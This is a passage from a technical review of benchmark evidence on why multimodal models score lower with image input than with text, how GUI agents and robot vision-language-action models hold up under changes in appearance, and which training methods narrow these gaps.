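The gap is measured in percentage points. A gap of 10 means the model answers 10 more questions per hundred correctly from text than from images, and a negative gap means it does better from images. Most of the effort goes into making the text and image versions of the questions equivalent and finding out why the scores differ.

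### Setting up the comparison

For the settings page, a developer could generate a few hundred versions with random boxes ticked and random values in the fields, take a screenshot of each, and have a serializer write the same labels and states as text. The question, instructions and limit on answer length should be the same for the screenshot and the text. Random values stop the model from guessing, as the random colours did in *Grid2Matrix*. *VLMs Read Aloud* included a similar check using invented records that no model could know in advance, and found that using an image instead of text lowered scores by up to 15.4 points.

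Measuring the gap between text and image input requires testing a model on the same questions in both forms. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) instead reports a "gap" between scores on exam questions without figures and different questions with them. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 47.2 percent on the first group and 71.3 percent on the second, a gap of −24.1 points. After fine-tuning, and with reference documents to consult, the gap was +14.1 points. Almost all of that change came from a 35-point rise on questions without figures, while the score on questions with figures fell by 3 points. Because the two groups contain different questions, these gaps are weak evidence of how much image input lowers the model's score.

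A third score helps to separate reading from reasoning. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Reading, Not Thinking*, obtained it in two ways. In two-pass extraction, the model transcribes the image, and then answers from its own transcript in a new request without the image. In one-pass extraction, it transcribes and answers in a single response, with the image still available. Only the two-pass version fully separates the steps. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, use the two-pass score to split the gap into two parts:

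text − image = (text − own transcript) + (own transcript − image)

Part of the gap between text and image input comes from transcription errors. The rest is what the model loses by working directly from an image, even though it can transcribe that image.

Suppose a developer tests an agent's model on 200 questions about settings pages. These numbers are invented.

| Input | Correct answers | Score |
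|---|---|---|
| Text | 180 of 200 | 90% |
| The model's own transcript | 174 of 200 | 87% |
| Screenshot | 150 of 200 | 75% |

The gap between text and image input is 15 points, of which 3 come from transcription and 12 from working directly on the screenshot. A sharper screenshot might recover the 3 points, and having the model write out the page before answering might recover most of the 12.

The developer should also use McNemar's test, as Sun and colleagues do, to check that the gap is not due to chance. The test uses only the questions that the model got right with one input and wrong with the other. Suppose the model got 38 questions right only from text and 8 right only from the screenshot. If the form of the input made no difference, each of these 46 questions would be equally likely to favor text or the screenshot, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 100,000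 tests. With only 20 questions in total, the same 15-point gap could come from a split of 4 to 1, which chance would match or exceed more than a third of the time.

### Arithmetic problems as images

Sun and colleagues tested seven models on seven benchmarks. Five of the benchmarks are text-only and cover general knowledge (MMLU), school science (ARC), graduate science (GPQA), programming (HumanEval) and school arithmetic (GSM8K). The team rendered their text in black on a white image of 1280 by 720 pixels. The other two benchmarks use real documents, namely scientific papers (QASPER) and Wikipedia pages (SQuAD). The five input modes were text, an image containing both problem and instructions, an image of the problem with typed instructions, and the two kinds of extraction.

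The arithmetic problems produced the largest gaps. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model solved. The last column comes from a follow-up test of the six open models that added the sentence "Please think step-by-step" inside the image.

| Model | Text | All in image | Image, typed instructions | One-pass | Two-pass | All in image, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8 | 96.5 | 85.1 | 77.9 | 68.2 | – |
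| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3 | 95.3 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 94.5 | 95.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1 | 94.9 | 4.5 | 66.4 | 96.1 | 95.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6 | 30.7 | 39.6 | 56.9 | 94.8 | 87.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0 | 42.5 | 49.5 | 73.9 | 87.9 | 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5 | 24.8 | 20.2 | 20.1 | 20.2 | 40.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8 | 8.1 | 4.9 | 75.9 | 55.1 | 73.2 |

Only two models in the paper's table drop by more than 60 points, although the text says "several models" do. Qwen3-VL-8B lost 63 points when everything was in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost 91 points when the instructions were typed, but almost nothing when everything was in the image. The column with typed instructions is the closest to how an agent works, because an agent usually receives a typed request and a screenshot. GPT-5.2 lost 11 points in that column, but none with everything in the image.

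Qwen3-VL-8B could read the problems, since it solved 94.8 percent of them from its own transcripts, but it mostly skipped the calculation when working from the image. Its responses averaged 617 characters for text input and 32 for image input, where they were often just a number between answer tags. In one example, a hiker has covered 6 of 12 miles in two hours and wants to average 4 miles an hour. The model worked out from the text that one hour and six miles remained and answered 6, but it wrote only "12" when given the image. Asking it to think step by step raised its image score from 30.7 to 87.0 percent without any training.

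Sun and colleagues conclude that images make models less likely to reason, and that this causes more of the gap than misreading does. The evidence is strong for Qwen3-VL-8B but weaker for InternVL3-8B, which wrote slightly more for images (142 words on average) than for text (131) and still scored 35 points lower on images. Asking for steps helped that model too, so the content of its answers may matter more than their length.

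The team also had GPT-5.2 sort 5,245 errors into categories, which people reviewed. Calculation errors made up 16.7 percent of errors on images and 11.1 percent on text, while the share of reasoning errors hardly changed. Sun and colleagues take this to mean that image input doesn't impair the ability to reason. But if a model makes twice as many errors on images and the same share are reasoning errors, it makes twice as many reasoning errors. The difference in calculation errors was also no longer significant when the team compared the same models on the same benchmarks.

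#### Low text scores and failed controls

Pixtral-12B solved 3.8 percent of the problems from text, probably because of how it answered. The prompt asked for only the final answer between the tags, so the model may have given a number without working it out, or the scoring program may have failed to find its answer. The model had no image to misread, and it can do the arithmetic, since it reached 75.9 percent when it transcribed the image and answered in one response. The gap between its text and image scores is −4.3 points, which would suggest that Pixtral reads images better than text, but the unreliable text score makes this number meaningless. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's text score of 19.5 percent has the same problem.

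A text score can also be too low and still look plausible. InternVL3-8B scored 59.8 percent on MMLU from the original text and 71.9 percent from its own transcripts of the images. A transcript shouldn't produce a better score than the original, so something about the text condition lowered the model's score. Its answers in that condition averaged fewer than five words.

The transcript control can also fail. GPT-5.2 solved 96.5 percent of the arithmetic problems from the images but only 68.2 percent from its own transcripts, so it could evidently read the images better than it transcribed them. The cause is unclear, but the model may have followed instructions in the images instead of transcribing them. When the team asked two open models to transcribe 300 images in another test, 15 responses followed the written instruction to answer the question instead of transcribing the image. A developer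 should therefore read some transcripts before using them to split the gap, and should keep instructions out of the image where possible.

### Fonts, resolution and real documents

Changing only the font moved accuracy by up to 38 points in Sun and colleagues' tests. They compared their default font with inverted colours, a monospaced font and a handwriting font. Of 60 comparisons, 38 showed a significant difference. Handwriting lowered accuracy the most and was the only style that lowered it on average. A gap measured in a single font therefore partly reflects that font, so a developer should measure it with the fonts that appear in the agent's real applications.

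Sun and colleagues argue that misreading doesn't fully explain why handwriting lowers scores, because two models transcribed it with only 0.9 to 6.1 percent of words wrong. They tested transcription on 50 questions for each of six model-benchmark pairs. In five of the six, the model scored at least as high on those handwritten questions as on the full benchmark in the default font, so the test mostly covers cases where handwriting may not have lowered scores.

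Most of the models kept their accuracy on ARC at half the image's original width and height, but lost it quickly at lower resolutions. InternVL3.5-8B, which has a component that adjusts resolution, was unaffected.

Character size is a more useful measure for screenshots, and *VLMs Read Aloud* found that a model needs larger characters to use text than to transcribe it. For each of 300 questions, the study drew only the passage needed to answer it and enlarged the image until the characters were 6, 9, 15 or 24 pixels tall. On questions that Qwen3-VL-8B could answer from text input, its transcripts of the images contained the answer 49 percent of the time at 9 pixels and 86 percent at 15, with little gain after that. When it answered directly from the image, it was right 64 percent of the time at 15 pixels and 81 percent at 24, which takes 2.6 times as many visual tokens as 15. When it answered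 from its own transcript, it was right 79 percent of the time at 15 pixels.

The 16-pixel label in the 4K screenshot shrinks to under 11 pixels tall at most of the commercial settings compared earlier. Other models may have different thresholds, but these results suggest that text can be transcribed correctly but still be too small for the agent to act on.

Real documents gave mixed results. On QASPER, all five models in the main comparison scored 10 to 34 points higher with page images than with text. GPT-5.2 rose from 51.9 percent with text to 77.3 percent with images. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the pages resemble the PDFs in the models' training data. But when they rendered the papers' plain text as images, GPT-5.2 still scored about 71 percent, so the original layout accounts for only about 6 points of its 25-point gain. InternVL3-8B fits their explanation better. It scored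 54.4 percent on the original pages and 44.6 percent on the rendered text, which is about the same as its score with text input.

The results also depend on the scoring method. GPT-5 graded the answers for the main QASPER scores. On an older measure that counts shared words, GPT-5.2's advantage from images shrinks to 4 points, and InternVL3-8B scores lower with images than with text. QASPER is still a counterexample to the view that text is always better, but the size of the advantage from images is uncertain.

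The paper reports that image input raised accuracy on SQuAD by 5.1 points on average, but this average applies to passages the team redrew themselves, with typed instructions. On screenshots of the actual Wikipedia pages, the same seven models averaged 6.4 points lower than on text when the instructions were typed, and 5.9 points lower when everything was in the image. This comparison has only 100 questions, and some pages had changed since the passages were copied for the dataset, so the text and screenshots did not always match.

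### The loss that remains when a model reasons

Lau and colleagues also presented math problems as images, but in every condition they gave the model a typed instruction to reason. The gap between text and image input was much smaller on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Text | Own transcript | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
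| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 |

The average gap is 7.2 points, and using the models' own transcripts removes nearly all of it. Drawing the same problems as square images widened the gap for all four models.

The two studies' results for Qwen3-VL-8B are consistent. Sun and colleagues measured a 63-point gap on arithmetic, which fell to about 7 points when the image included an instruction to work step by step. Lau and colleagues, who always asked for reasoning, measured a gap of 5 points. Skipped reasoning can therefore explain most of the 63-point gap, but something else seems to cause the last few points.

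Lau and colleagues argue that the remaining loss occurs because the model fails to use what it has read, noting that 92 percent of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers came on problems it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the model transcribed 97 percent of the problems correctly and got about a quarter of all the problems wrong even when given them as text. The difference between the transcript and image columns is better evidence. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) also found that models transcribe drawn passages almost perfectly but use them differently from the same passages given as text. However, its transcription score measures how much of the wording matches, so one wrong digit in a long passage would barely lower it.

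*VLMs Read Aloud* proposes, more specifically, that the gap arises because models use text in an image poorly until they have put it into words. To exclude reading errors, the study counts only questions whose correct answer appears in a separate transcript by the same model. On those questions, with characters 15 pixels tall, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 66.4 percent correctly from its own transcript and 55.7 percent from the image. When it was wrong, it usually chose another name or item from the same passage. Larger models read more of the text, but the gap did not shrink. It was 11.3 points for the 2-billion-parameter version and 14.0 for the 32-billion one.

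Models trained to write out their thinking before answering had little or no gap, and nearly nine in ten of their written thoughts quoted the passage. When two of these models were made to skip the thinking, their gaps rose from −1.5 to 11.2 points and from 6.0 to 13.1. Giving them their own transcripts of the passage, written before they had seen the question, restored about two-thirds of the benefit of thinking. Since a transcript contains no reasoning about the question, most of that benefit must have come from having the passage as text.

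The study also edited the models' thoughts. Shortened versions helped when they still stated the answer and otherwise had no effect. This would be weak evidence alone, because leaving the answer in comes close to telling the model what to say. But the models gave the stated answer at least 90 percent of the time when it was correct, and only 23 or 37 percent of the time, depending on the model, when it was a wrong answer from the same passage.

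### Replacing words with pictures

The images discussed so far all contained text, but screens also contain icons, photographs and diagrams. *TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual words in MMLU questions with generated images of the things they name. A question about drawing aces from a pack of cards might show pictures of an ace and of cards, with the rest of the sentence still in text. The benchmark has 1,516 questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each.

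A question was kept only if Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash answered the original correctly, failed when the chosen words were missing, and answered correctly again when captions replaced the pictures. The second condition ensures that the answer depends on the pictures, and the third ensures that a model can recover the pictures' meaning.

All 42 models did worse with pictures than with text. The gap averaged 19.6 points and ranged from 4.2 for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. The team ran two controls on nine of the models. In one, they restored the original text and added blank white images of the same size. In the other, they replaced each chosen word with a picture of the written word. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

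| Model | Text | Text and blank images | Pictures of the words | Pictures of the things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.4 | 98.3 | 97.6 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 90.3 |
| InternVL3-78B | 94.3 | 93.8 | 87.3 | 68.5 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 92.5 | 93.5 | 91.7 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.3 | 90.6 | 76.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 88.9 | 89.0 | 87.6 | 78.0 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 71.0 | 70.2 | 31.5 | 30.1 |
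| Qwen3-VL-4B | 70.7 | 71.4 | 69.0 | 52.3 |
| InternVL3-1B | 50.2 | 49.3 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

Blank images changed accuracy by at most one point, so the longer input does not cause the loss. For seven of the nine models, pictures of words lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 7 points, and most of the gap appeared only with pictures of things. For LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-1B, nearly all of the gap appeared with pictures of words, so those two models have difficulty using even short written words in an image.

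Some pictures were ambiguous. Two people shown 213 pictures picked the intended meaning from four options, one 92 percent of the time and the other 89 percent. Strong models lost only 4 to 8 points on the same pictures, so ambiguity probably explains little of the 20-to-40-point gaps. Photographs found by search lowered accuracy by 4.6 points more than generated pictures did, perhaps because the photographs contain more distracting detail.

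#### Reasoning, prompts and scale

The gap averaged 10.1 points for reasoning models and 25.5 for other models. The reasoning models also tend to be newer and stronger, but comparing versions of the same model gives a similar result. The gap was 18.4 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and 10.9 for its thinking version, and 21.1 and 12.0 for the corresponding 8-billion-parameter versions.

Prompting an ordinary model to reason was less effective. Hua and colleagues tried step-by-step instructions and worked examples on three models. Accuracy rose on both text and images, so the gap did not reliably shrink. Step-by-step instructions widened the gap by about 3 points for Qwen3-VL-4B and narrowed it by about as much for the 8-billion-parameter version.

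Models trained with more computation had only slightly smaller gaps. Among open models without special reasoning training, a tenfold increase in computation was associated with a gap 2.8 points smaller, and computation explained only a quarter of the variation in the gap. The comparison leaves out the newest models because their developers don't publish how much computation they used.

#### Reading the size of a gap

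A small gap can mean that a model had little accuracy to lose. LLaVA-OV-0.5B had a gap of 16.2 points, against 45.8 for the 72-billion-parameter version. But it scored 40.9 percent on text and 24.7 percent on pictures, and the picture score is no better than guessing among four options. Hua and colleagues also divide the gap by the text score to allow for this, but that doesn't correct for guessing. Reporting both scores is safer. It also shows that the model with the smallest gap, Gemini-3-Flash, need not be the best choice, since Claude Opus 4.6 answered more picture questions correctly.

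The choice of filtering model also affects the size of the gap. Rebuilding the benchmark with GPT-5-mini instead of Gemini-2.0-Flash as the filter kept the nine models in the same order but raised Gemini-3-Flash's gap from 4.2 to 7.7 points.

A model's gap on one kind of content also does not predict its gap on another. Hua and colleagues compared eight models' results on their own benchmark with results on SEAM, an earlier benchmark that presents chess positions, molecules, music and graphs as text and as images. Models that scored well on one benchmark tended to score well on the other, but their gaps on the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). InternVL2.5-8B, for example, had a gap of 37.4 points on Hua and colleagues' pictures but did slightly better with images than with text on SEAM. Someone choosing a model to read invoices should therefore measure the gap on invoices.

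### Why both explanations can hold

Sun and colleagues blame the performance loss with image input on reduced reasoning, while Hua and colleagues find that most of it comes from recognising pictures of things. The two studies were unlikely to agree, because each used a test poorly suited to detecting the cause the other identified.

Sun and colleagues drew images that contain only text, so there are no objects to recognise. Hua and colleagues kept the instructions and most of each question as text, and in their standard prompt they asked for a single letter as the answer. With that prompt, an ordinary model would write little reasoning with or without pictures, so the pictures could hardly reduce it.

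The disagreement between Sun and colleagues and *VLMs Read Aloud* is more direct, since both used images of text. *VLMs Read Aloud* found that free-form reasoning recovered little and that quoting the passage closed the gap. But most of its questions can be answered with a fact stated in the passage, so they need little reasoning, whereas an arithmetic problem takes several steps. A step-by-step solution also repeats the problem's numbers, so Sun and colleagues' prompt makes the model write out text from the image as well as reason. Their experiment can't show how much each contributes. Having the model copy out the numbers and then answer immediately would help to separate the two effects.

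The likely cause of an agent's error depends on the task. A wrong total from a clearly displayed invoice suggests that the agent skipped the calculation. Picking the wrong value when several are legible fits the errors in *VLMs Read Aloud*, while confusing two icons is more likely a recognition failure. Transcribing the image helps with the first two kinds of error but can reduce accuracy when the answer is in a picture. It lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by 8.3 points on real documents when the evidence was purely pictorial.

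### Newer models

The gap is much smaller in recent models, though it hasn't disappeared. Lau and colleagues tested three models from 2026 on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The percentages below are for the same questions given as text and as images.

| Model | MATH-500, text | MATH-500, image | GPQA-Diamond, text | GPQA-Diamond, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
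| Gemini-3.6-Flash | 95.9 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 77.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.7 | 94.0 | 76.1 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 97.0 | 94.2 | 73.9 | 65.6 |

The average gap is 2.5 points on the mathematics questions and 7.5 points on the science questions. The models solve nearly all the mathematics problems, which leaves less room for a gap, so developers should test with questions that are hard for the model. These scores don't separate reading errors from reasoning errors, so a misread subscript in a chemical formula would count the same as a skipped step.

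*VLMs Read Aloud* also tested GPT-6.1 and Gemini 4 in October 2026, on only 90 questions each. GPT-6.1 had a gap of 3.6 points, or about three questions, and Gemini 4 had none. The result also depends on legibility. Gemini 4 was given 600 questions about long documents shrunk until the characters were about 6 pixels tall. It scored 75.7 percent from the images and 82.3 percent from text that a smaller model had extracted after enlarging the relevant pages. Some of that gain may come from picking out the right pages.

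None of these tests used an agent's screenshots, which mix small text with icons and layout, so they can't predict the gap for a particular agent.

### Training the gap away

Sun and colleagues reduced the gap by training models on their own reasoning, a method called self-distillation. The model first solves problems given as text. The team keeps the solutions that reach the right answer, pairs each with an image of its problem, and trains the model to write the same solution from the image. Training on about 7,000 arithmetic problems took two hours on one GPU and raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on images from 30.7 to 92.7 percent, compared with 94.1 percent on text.

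The benefit partly carried over to other subjects. InternVL3-8B, trained on the same arithmetic problems, went from 33.9 to 68.0 percent on MMLU questions shown as images. But the gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at text. Training Qwen3-VL-8B on MMLU reduced its gap on that benchmark from 7.4 points to 0.5, mostly because its text score fell from 78.4 to 72.2 percent, while its image score rose by less than a point.

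Training a component can improve the score even if that component did not cause the fault. On arithmetic, training only the language model gave the full gain. But training only the encoder also raised the image score to 85.3 percent, even though the model could already transcribe the problems well enough to solve them.

Lau and colleagues' method, TIGER, uses reinforcement learning on problems that a model solves as text but fails as images. The model tries several solutions, and training favours those that reach the right answer. TIGER raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score on the MATH-500 images from 70.9 to 82.4 percent. The paper compares this with the untrained model's text score of 75.5, but the trained model may also have improved on text, so the comparison can't show that the gap has closed. Training on the same problems as text raised the image score to 79.3, so most of the gain came from general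 practice at solving problems. TIGER also improved results on real images, although the gain on charts was only 0.9 points.

Hua and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B on about 117,000 conversations in which pictures replaced some of the words. This narrowed the model's gap from 23.2 points to 16.7, while training on the same conversations as plain text widened it to 26.8. The widening may matter to a team that fine-tunes an agent's model only on written records of tasks.

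The gains depended on the kind of image used in training. Training on pictures of objects raised accuracy on the picture questions from 44.7 to 51.3 percent, and accuracy at reading words in photographs from 90.0 to 92.0 percent. Training on pictures of words raised word-reading accuracy to 92.7 percent but slightly lowered accuracy on the picture questions, to 43.9 percent. A team that wants an agent to read screens better should probably include screenshots in the training data.

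## Testing under ordinary changes in appearance

A text-image gap measured on one set of screenshots applies only to those screenshots. A settings page looks different when a user zooms out, switches to dark mode or gets the site's new design. An agent that used to tick the right box may then tick the wrong one, even though nobody is attacking it.

### Changing one thing at a time

The basic test holds the task fixed and changes one feature of the picture. For the settings page, the developer would restore the shop's database to the same state before each run, keep the model, prompt and step limit unchanged, and run the agent at 100 percent zoom and then at 70 percent. A drop in success could be due to the zoom or to chance, so the developer would run each version several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

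As with the text-image gap, the developer should report the scores with and without the changes, as well as the drop. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on web and phone tasks with and without everyday disturbances such as pop-ups and delays. Self-Operating Computer's success rate fell from 85.6 to 71.4 percent, and WebVoyager's fell from 31.3 to 17.9 percent. Both lost about the same number of points, but Self-Operating Computer lost a sixth of its successes, while WebVoyager lost more than two-fifths.

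A task counts as done in these scores if the agent succeeded in at least one of three runs, which hides some unreliability. If the chance of success for a user who asks once falls from 90 to 60 percent, the chance of at least one success in three independent runs falls only from 99.9 to 93.6 percent.

### Zoom, restyling and smaller text

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested a single step of an agent's work, finding the right element to click. The study took 390 steps from recorded web sessions and showed each page in four versions: unchanged, at 70 percent zoom, with smaller text, and with new styling and shuffled buttons. Three open 7-billion-parameter models had to find the same element in all four. They received both direct instructions ("click the Submit button") and relative ones ("click the button above Email"),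 with and without written reasoning, which gives 4,680 before-and-after pairs for each change.

| Change | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Outcomes that changed | Net drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| New styling and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

Restyling changed about one outcome in seven, almost as many as zooming out, but it helped nearly as often as it hurt. A developer who looked only at average accuracy would therefore miss most of its effect. Accuracy dropped significantly under McNemar's test in 9 of 12 comparisons for zoom, one for restyling and none for smaller text.

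Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised where elements usually appear at a fixed scale. Some failures support this, because the model clicked where the target had been before the zoom. But 70 percent zoom also halves the area of every button, so a slightly inaccurate click that hit the button before may now miss it. Zooming in would help separate the two explanations, because it moves the elements but makes them easier to hit. *DiMo-GUI* (2025) similarly reports that models locate elements less accurately as screenshot resolution rises, and attributes this to redundant detail and the small size of the controls.

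Training on altered screenshots didn't help. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned one of the models, UI-TARS-1.5, on about 25,000 examples, and its accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions fell from 85.3 to 77.2 percent. They updated only 0.042 percent of its parameters, so more thorough training might do better. They did not vary image compression or window size, both of which can differ between a developer's laptop and the server where the agent runs.

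### The same websites in six designs

A real redesign changes many things at once. *TIMEWARP* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) uses an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each built in six versions that imitate web design from different eras. The tasks and data stay the same across versions, while the appearance, page code and some workflows change. The models received each page as HTML, as an accessibility tree, as a screenshot, or as a screenshot with numbered boxes on the clickable elements. The table gives the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed, averaged over three runs.

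| Model and observation | All versions | Worst version | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, HTML | 24.3 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, accessibility tree | 23.0 | 19.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, screenshot | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, numbered boxes | 11.9 | 2.6 | 21.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B, HTML | 15.3 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, accessibility tree | 18.3 | 15.2 | 21.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B, screenshot | 8.8 | 8.1 | 10.7 |
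| Gemma-3-12B, numbered boxes | 11.0 | 7.4 | 14.8 |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents are more robust with text than with images. The evidence is strong for Qwen3-VL-8B, whose success rate varied by 18.8 points between site versions with numbered boxes and by 7.4 points with HTML. It did worst on the two oldest designs, which date from a period when some sites put the search box at the bottom of the page.

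The evidence from Gemma is weaker. Its results varied by about 7 points with either numbered boxes or HTML, though a loss of that size is a larger share of a lower score. Both models' results varied least with plain screenshots, but Qwen3-VL-8B almost always failed with them, so its score had little room to fall. Each version was also tested on only about 100 goals, so chance alone could produce a spread of several points.

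Even with text input, training on a single design could lower an agent's success on another. Training the text-only Qwen3-4B on the oldest version barely changed its success on that version but roughly halved it on a modern one, from 18.8 to 9.7 percent. Training on five versions raised its success on the unseen sixth from 23.0 to 29.7 percent. Ishmam and Marino updated all the model's weights and found that the lightweight training Wang and colleagues used worked much less well.

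### Pop-ups, delays and interruptions

Stronger agents don't show the same clear advantage for structured input. Wu and colleagues tested agents running on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8. Visual disturbances, such as low-contrast text and cookie banners, reduced successes by 16.0 percent. Controls that behave unexpectedly reduced them by 23.1 percent, misleading content by 26.7 percent, and delays and interruptions by 35.3 percent. The visual figure is an average of widely varying results. A greyscale blur had almost no effect, while embedding another web page as a window within the page eliminated every success.

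Agents that click screen coordinates lost relatively little performance under visual disturbances, while several that pick elements from a structured list lost more. Wu and colleagues call this comparison exploratory because the agents differ in many other ways. They also created the web disturbances by editing the pages' code, so a pop-up adds elements to the DOM as well as to the screenshot. Ishmam and Marino provide a better comparison of observation types because they gave every type to the same model, but their models failed most of the tasks. Neither study shows how much robustness a strong model gains from switching to structured input.

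Task completion is also too narrow a measure because it misses unsafe actions. The share of runs in which Claude Computer Use did nothing unsafe fell from 98.6 to 78.6 percent under disturbance. A test on recorded screens can't show whether an agent recovers from such a mistake. *GUI-Robust* (2025), which covers seven kinds of interface anomaly, has this limit because it accepts only one sequence of actions per task. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) says that existing tests mostly use artificial or temporary changes and neglect lasting differences between users' apps.

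### Seven changes to a robot's task

Robot researchers have run larger one-factor tests, and some have tested whether a separate perception module makes a system more robust. Their systems are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and an instruction and output a robot's movements. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested ten such models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks, changing seven factors one at a time. The table gives success rates in percent for four of the models and the average drop in percentage points for all ten.

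| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | π0 | π0-fast | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 95.3 | 94.2 | 85.5 | – |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 16.8 | 15.8 | 66.4 | 62.1 |
| Robot's starting position | 37.2 | 43.7 | 6.6 | 24.8 | 60.1 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 51.4 | 79.4 | 75.8 | 39.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 72.3 | 70.4 | 70.3 | 29.7 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 68.2 | 79.6 | 73.0 | 29.6 |
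| Rewording | 81.5 | 73.2 | 61.0 | 63.3 | 25.3 |
| Background | 92.4 | 92.5 | 78.5 | 67.7 | 23.1 |

A camera on the robot's wrist helps when the outside camera moves, because the wrist camera's view of the object hardly changes. After such a move, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 59.7 percent of the time with a wrist camera and 16.8 percent without one. With the outside camera blacked out, three models with wrist cameras still succeeded 43 to 67 percent of the time.

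The wrist camera did not help with a new starting position. This is only partly a change in appearance, because the robot also has to move differently, and a model that has memorised a path fails even if it perceives the scene correctly. The layout results also suggest that models memorise positions, since adding extra objects made little difference to five of the models but moving the target lowered success sharply.

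Better vision cannot correct errors in movement. When Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to the robot's movements in *RobustVLA*, π0's success rate fell to 52.4 percent with noise at 2.5 percent of the maximum allowed value, and to zero at 5 percent. They also tested a method that removes distracting details from camera images. It raised success by an average of 4.0 points under image disturbances but did not improve it under other kinds of disturbance.

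### When robustness to rewording is a bad sign

Rewording the instruction reduced success less than most other changes did, and three models lost only 14 to 17 points. These small losses don't establish that the models understand language well, because a model that doesn't use the instruction would also lose little. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT no instruction at all, its success hardly changed on one group of tasks. They then asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup. Success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task. In training, the scene had usually been enough to identify the task, so the model could succeed without using the instruction.

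The shortcut fails when several tasks share a scene. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) used ten LIBERO tasks that all start from the same view. Rewording the instructions lowered the success rate of the VLA-Adapter model from 98.2 to 46.8 percent, and that of the much larger π0.5 from 93.0 to 73.6 percent.

A test of rewording also needs requests whose meaning changes. On a settings page, "turn on receipts by email" and "switch on emailed receipts" should lead the agent to the same checkbox, while "switch on the newsletter" should lead it to a different one.

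Test software can also make a model appear robust when it is not. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) reports that the usual code for LIBERO-PRO, a related benchmark, takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the benchmark rewords the task or changes its goal. The model therefore receives the old instruction in both cases, so it appears unaffected by rewording and incompetent when the goal changes. In an independent re-evaluation, π0.5 succeeded on 4 percent of the changed tasks with the old instruction and 26 percent with the correct one. Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which published scores this affects. Logging the exact text and image that reach the model would catch the mistake.

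### Whether separate perception modules help

If models fail because they memorise positions, giving them the positions explicitly might help. Singh and Kanjilal trained a detector that lists each object's type, location and orientation, much as a serializer does for a screen. They also trained a small model that acts on this list and on compact image and text vectors. The system succeeded in 72 percent of LIBERO-PRO episodes, against 53 percent for π0.5, the best earlier model of this type. When they moved the target 28 cm along one side of the table, the system succeeded 86.5 percent of the time and π0.5 10.5 percent.

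To check that the model used the list of object positions, the researchers gave each object another object's position in the list and left the camera images unchanged. The success rate fell from 96.5 to 21.5 percent. This shows that the list drives the robot's movements, but it also means that a wrong list can override a correct image.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the list, because the team also trained the system on about 130,000 rearranged demonstrations, while π0.5 learned from the originals. The detector recognises only LIBERO's objects, which it learned to identify from labels supplied by the simulator, and it needs the camera's exact position. A real robot would need another source for both the labels and the camera position. The system also performs worse when the objects' appearance changes. On one group of longer tasks with altered objects, it succeeded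 45 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for π0.5.

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) gave their model two separate inputs: a map of where the target is in the image and the name of the skill to perform. They tested it on the seven LIBERO-Plus changes and took π0.5's scores from another paper. The figures are success rates in percent.

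| Change | π0.5 | Separate location and skill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 88.6 |
| Camera viewpoint | 72.0 | 9.8 |
| Robot's starting position | 76.6 | 59.9 |
| Image noise | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Object layout | 86.0 | 67.3 |
| Lighting | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Rewording | 86.5 | 88.6 |
| Background | 95.2 | 87.5 |

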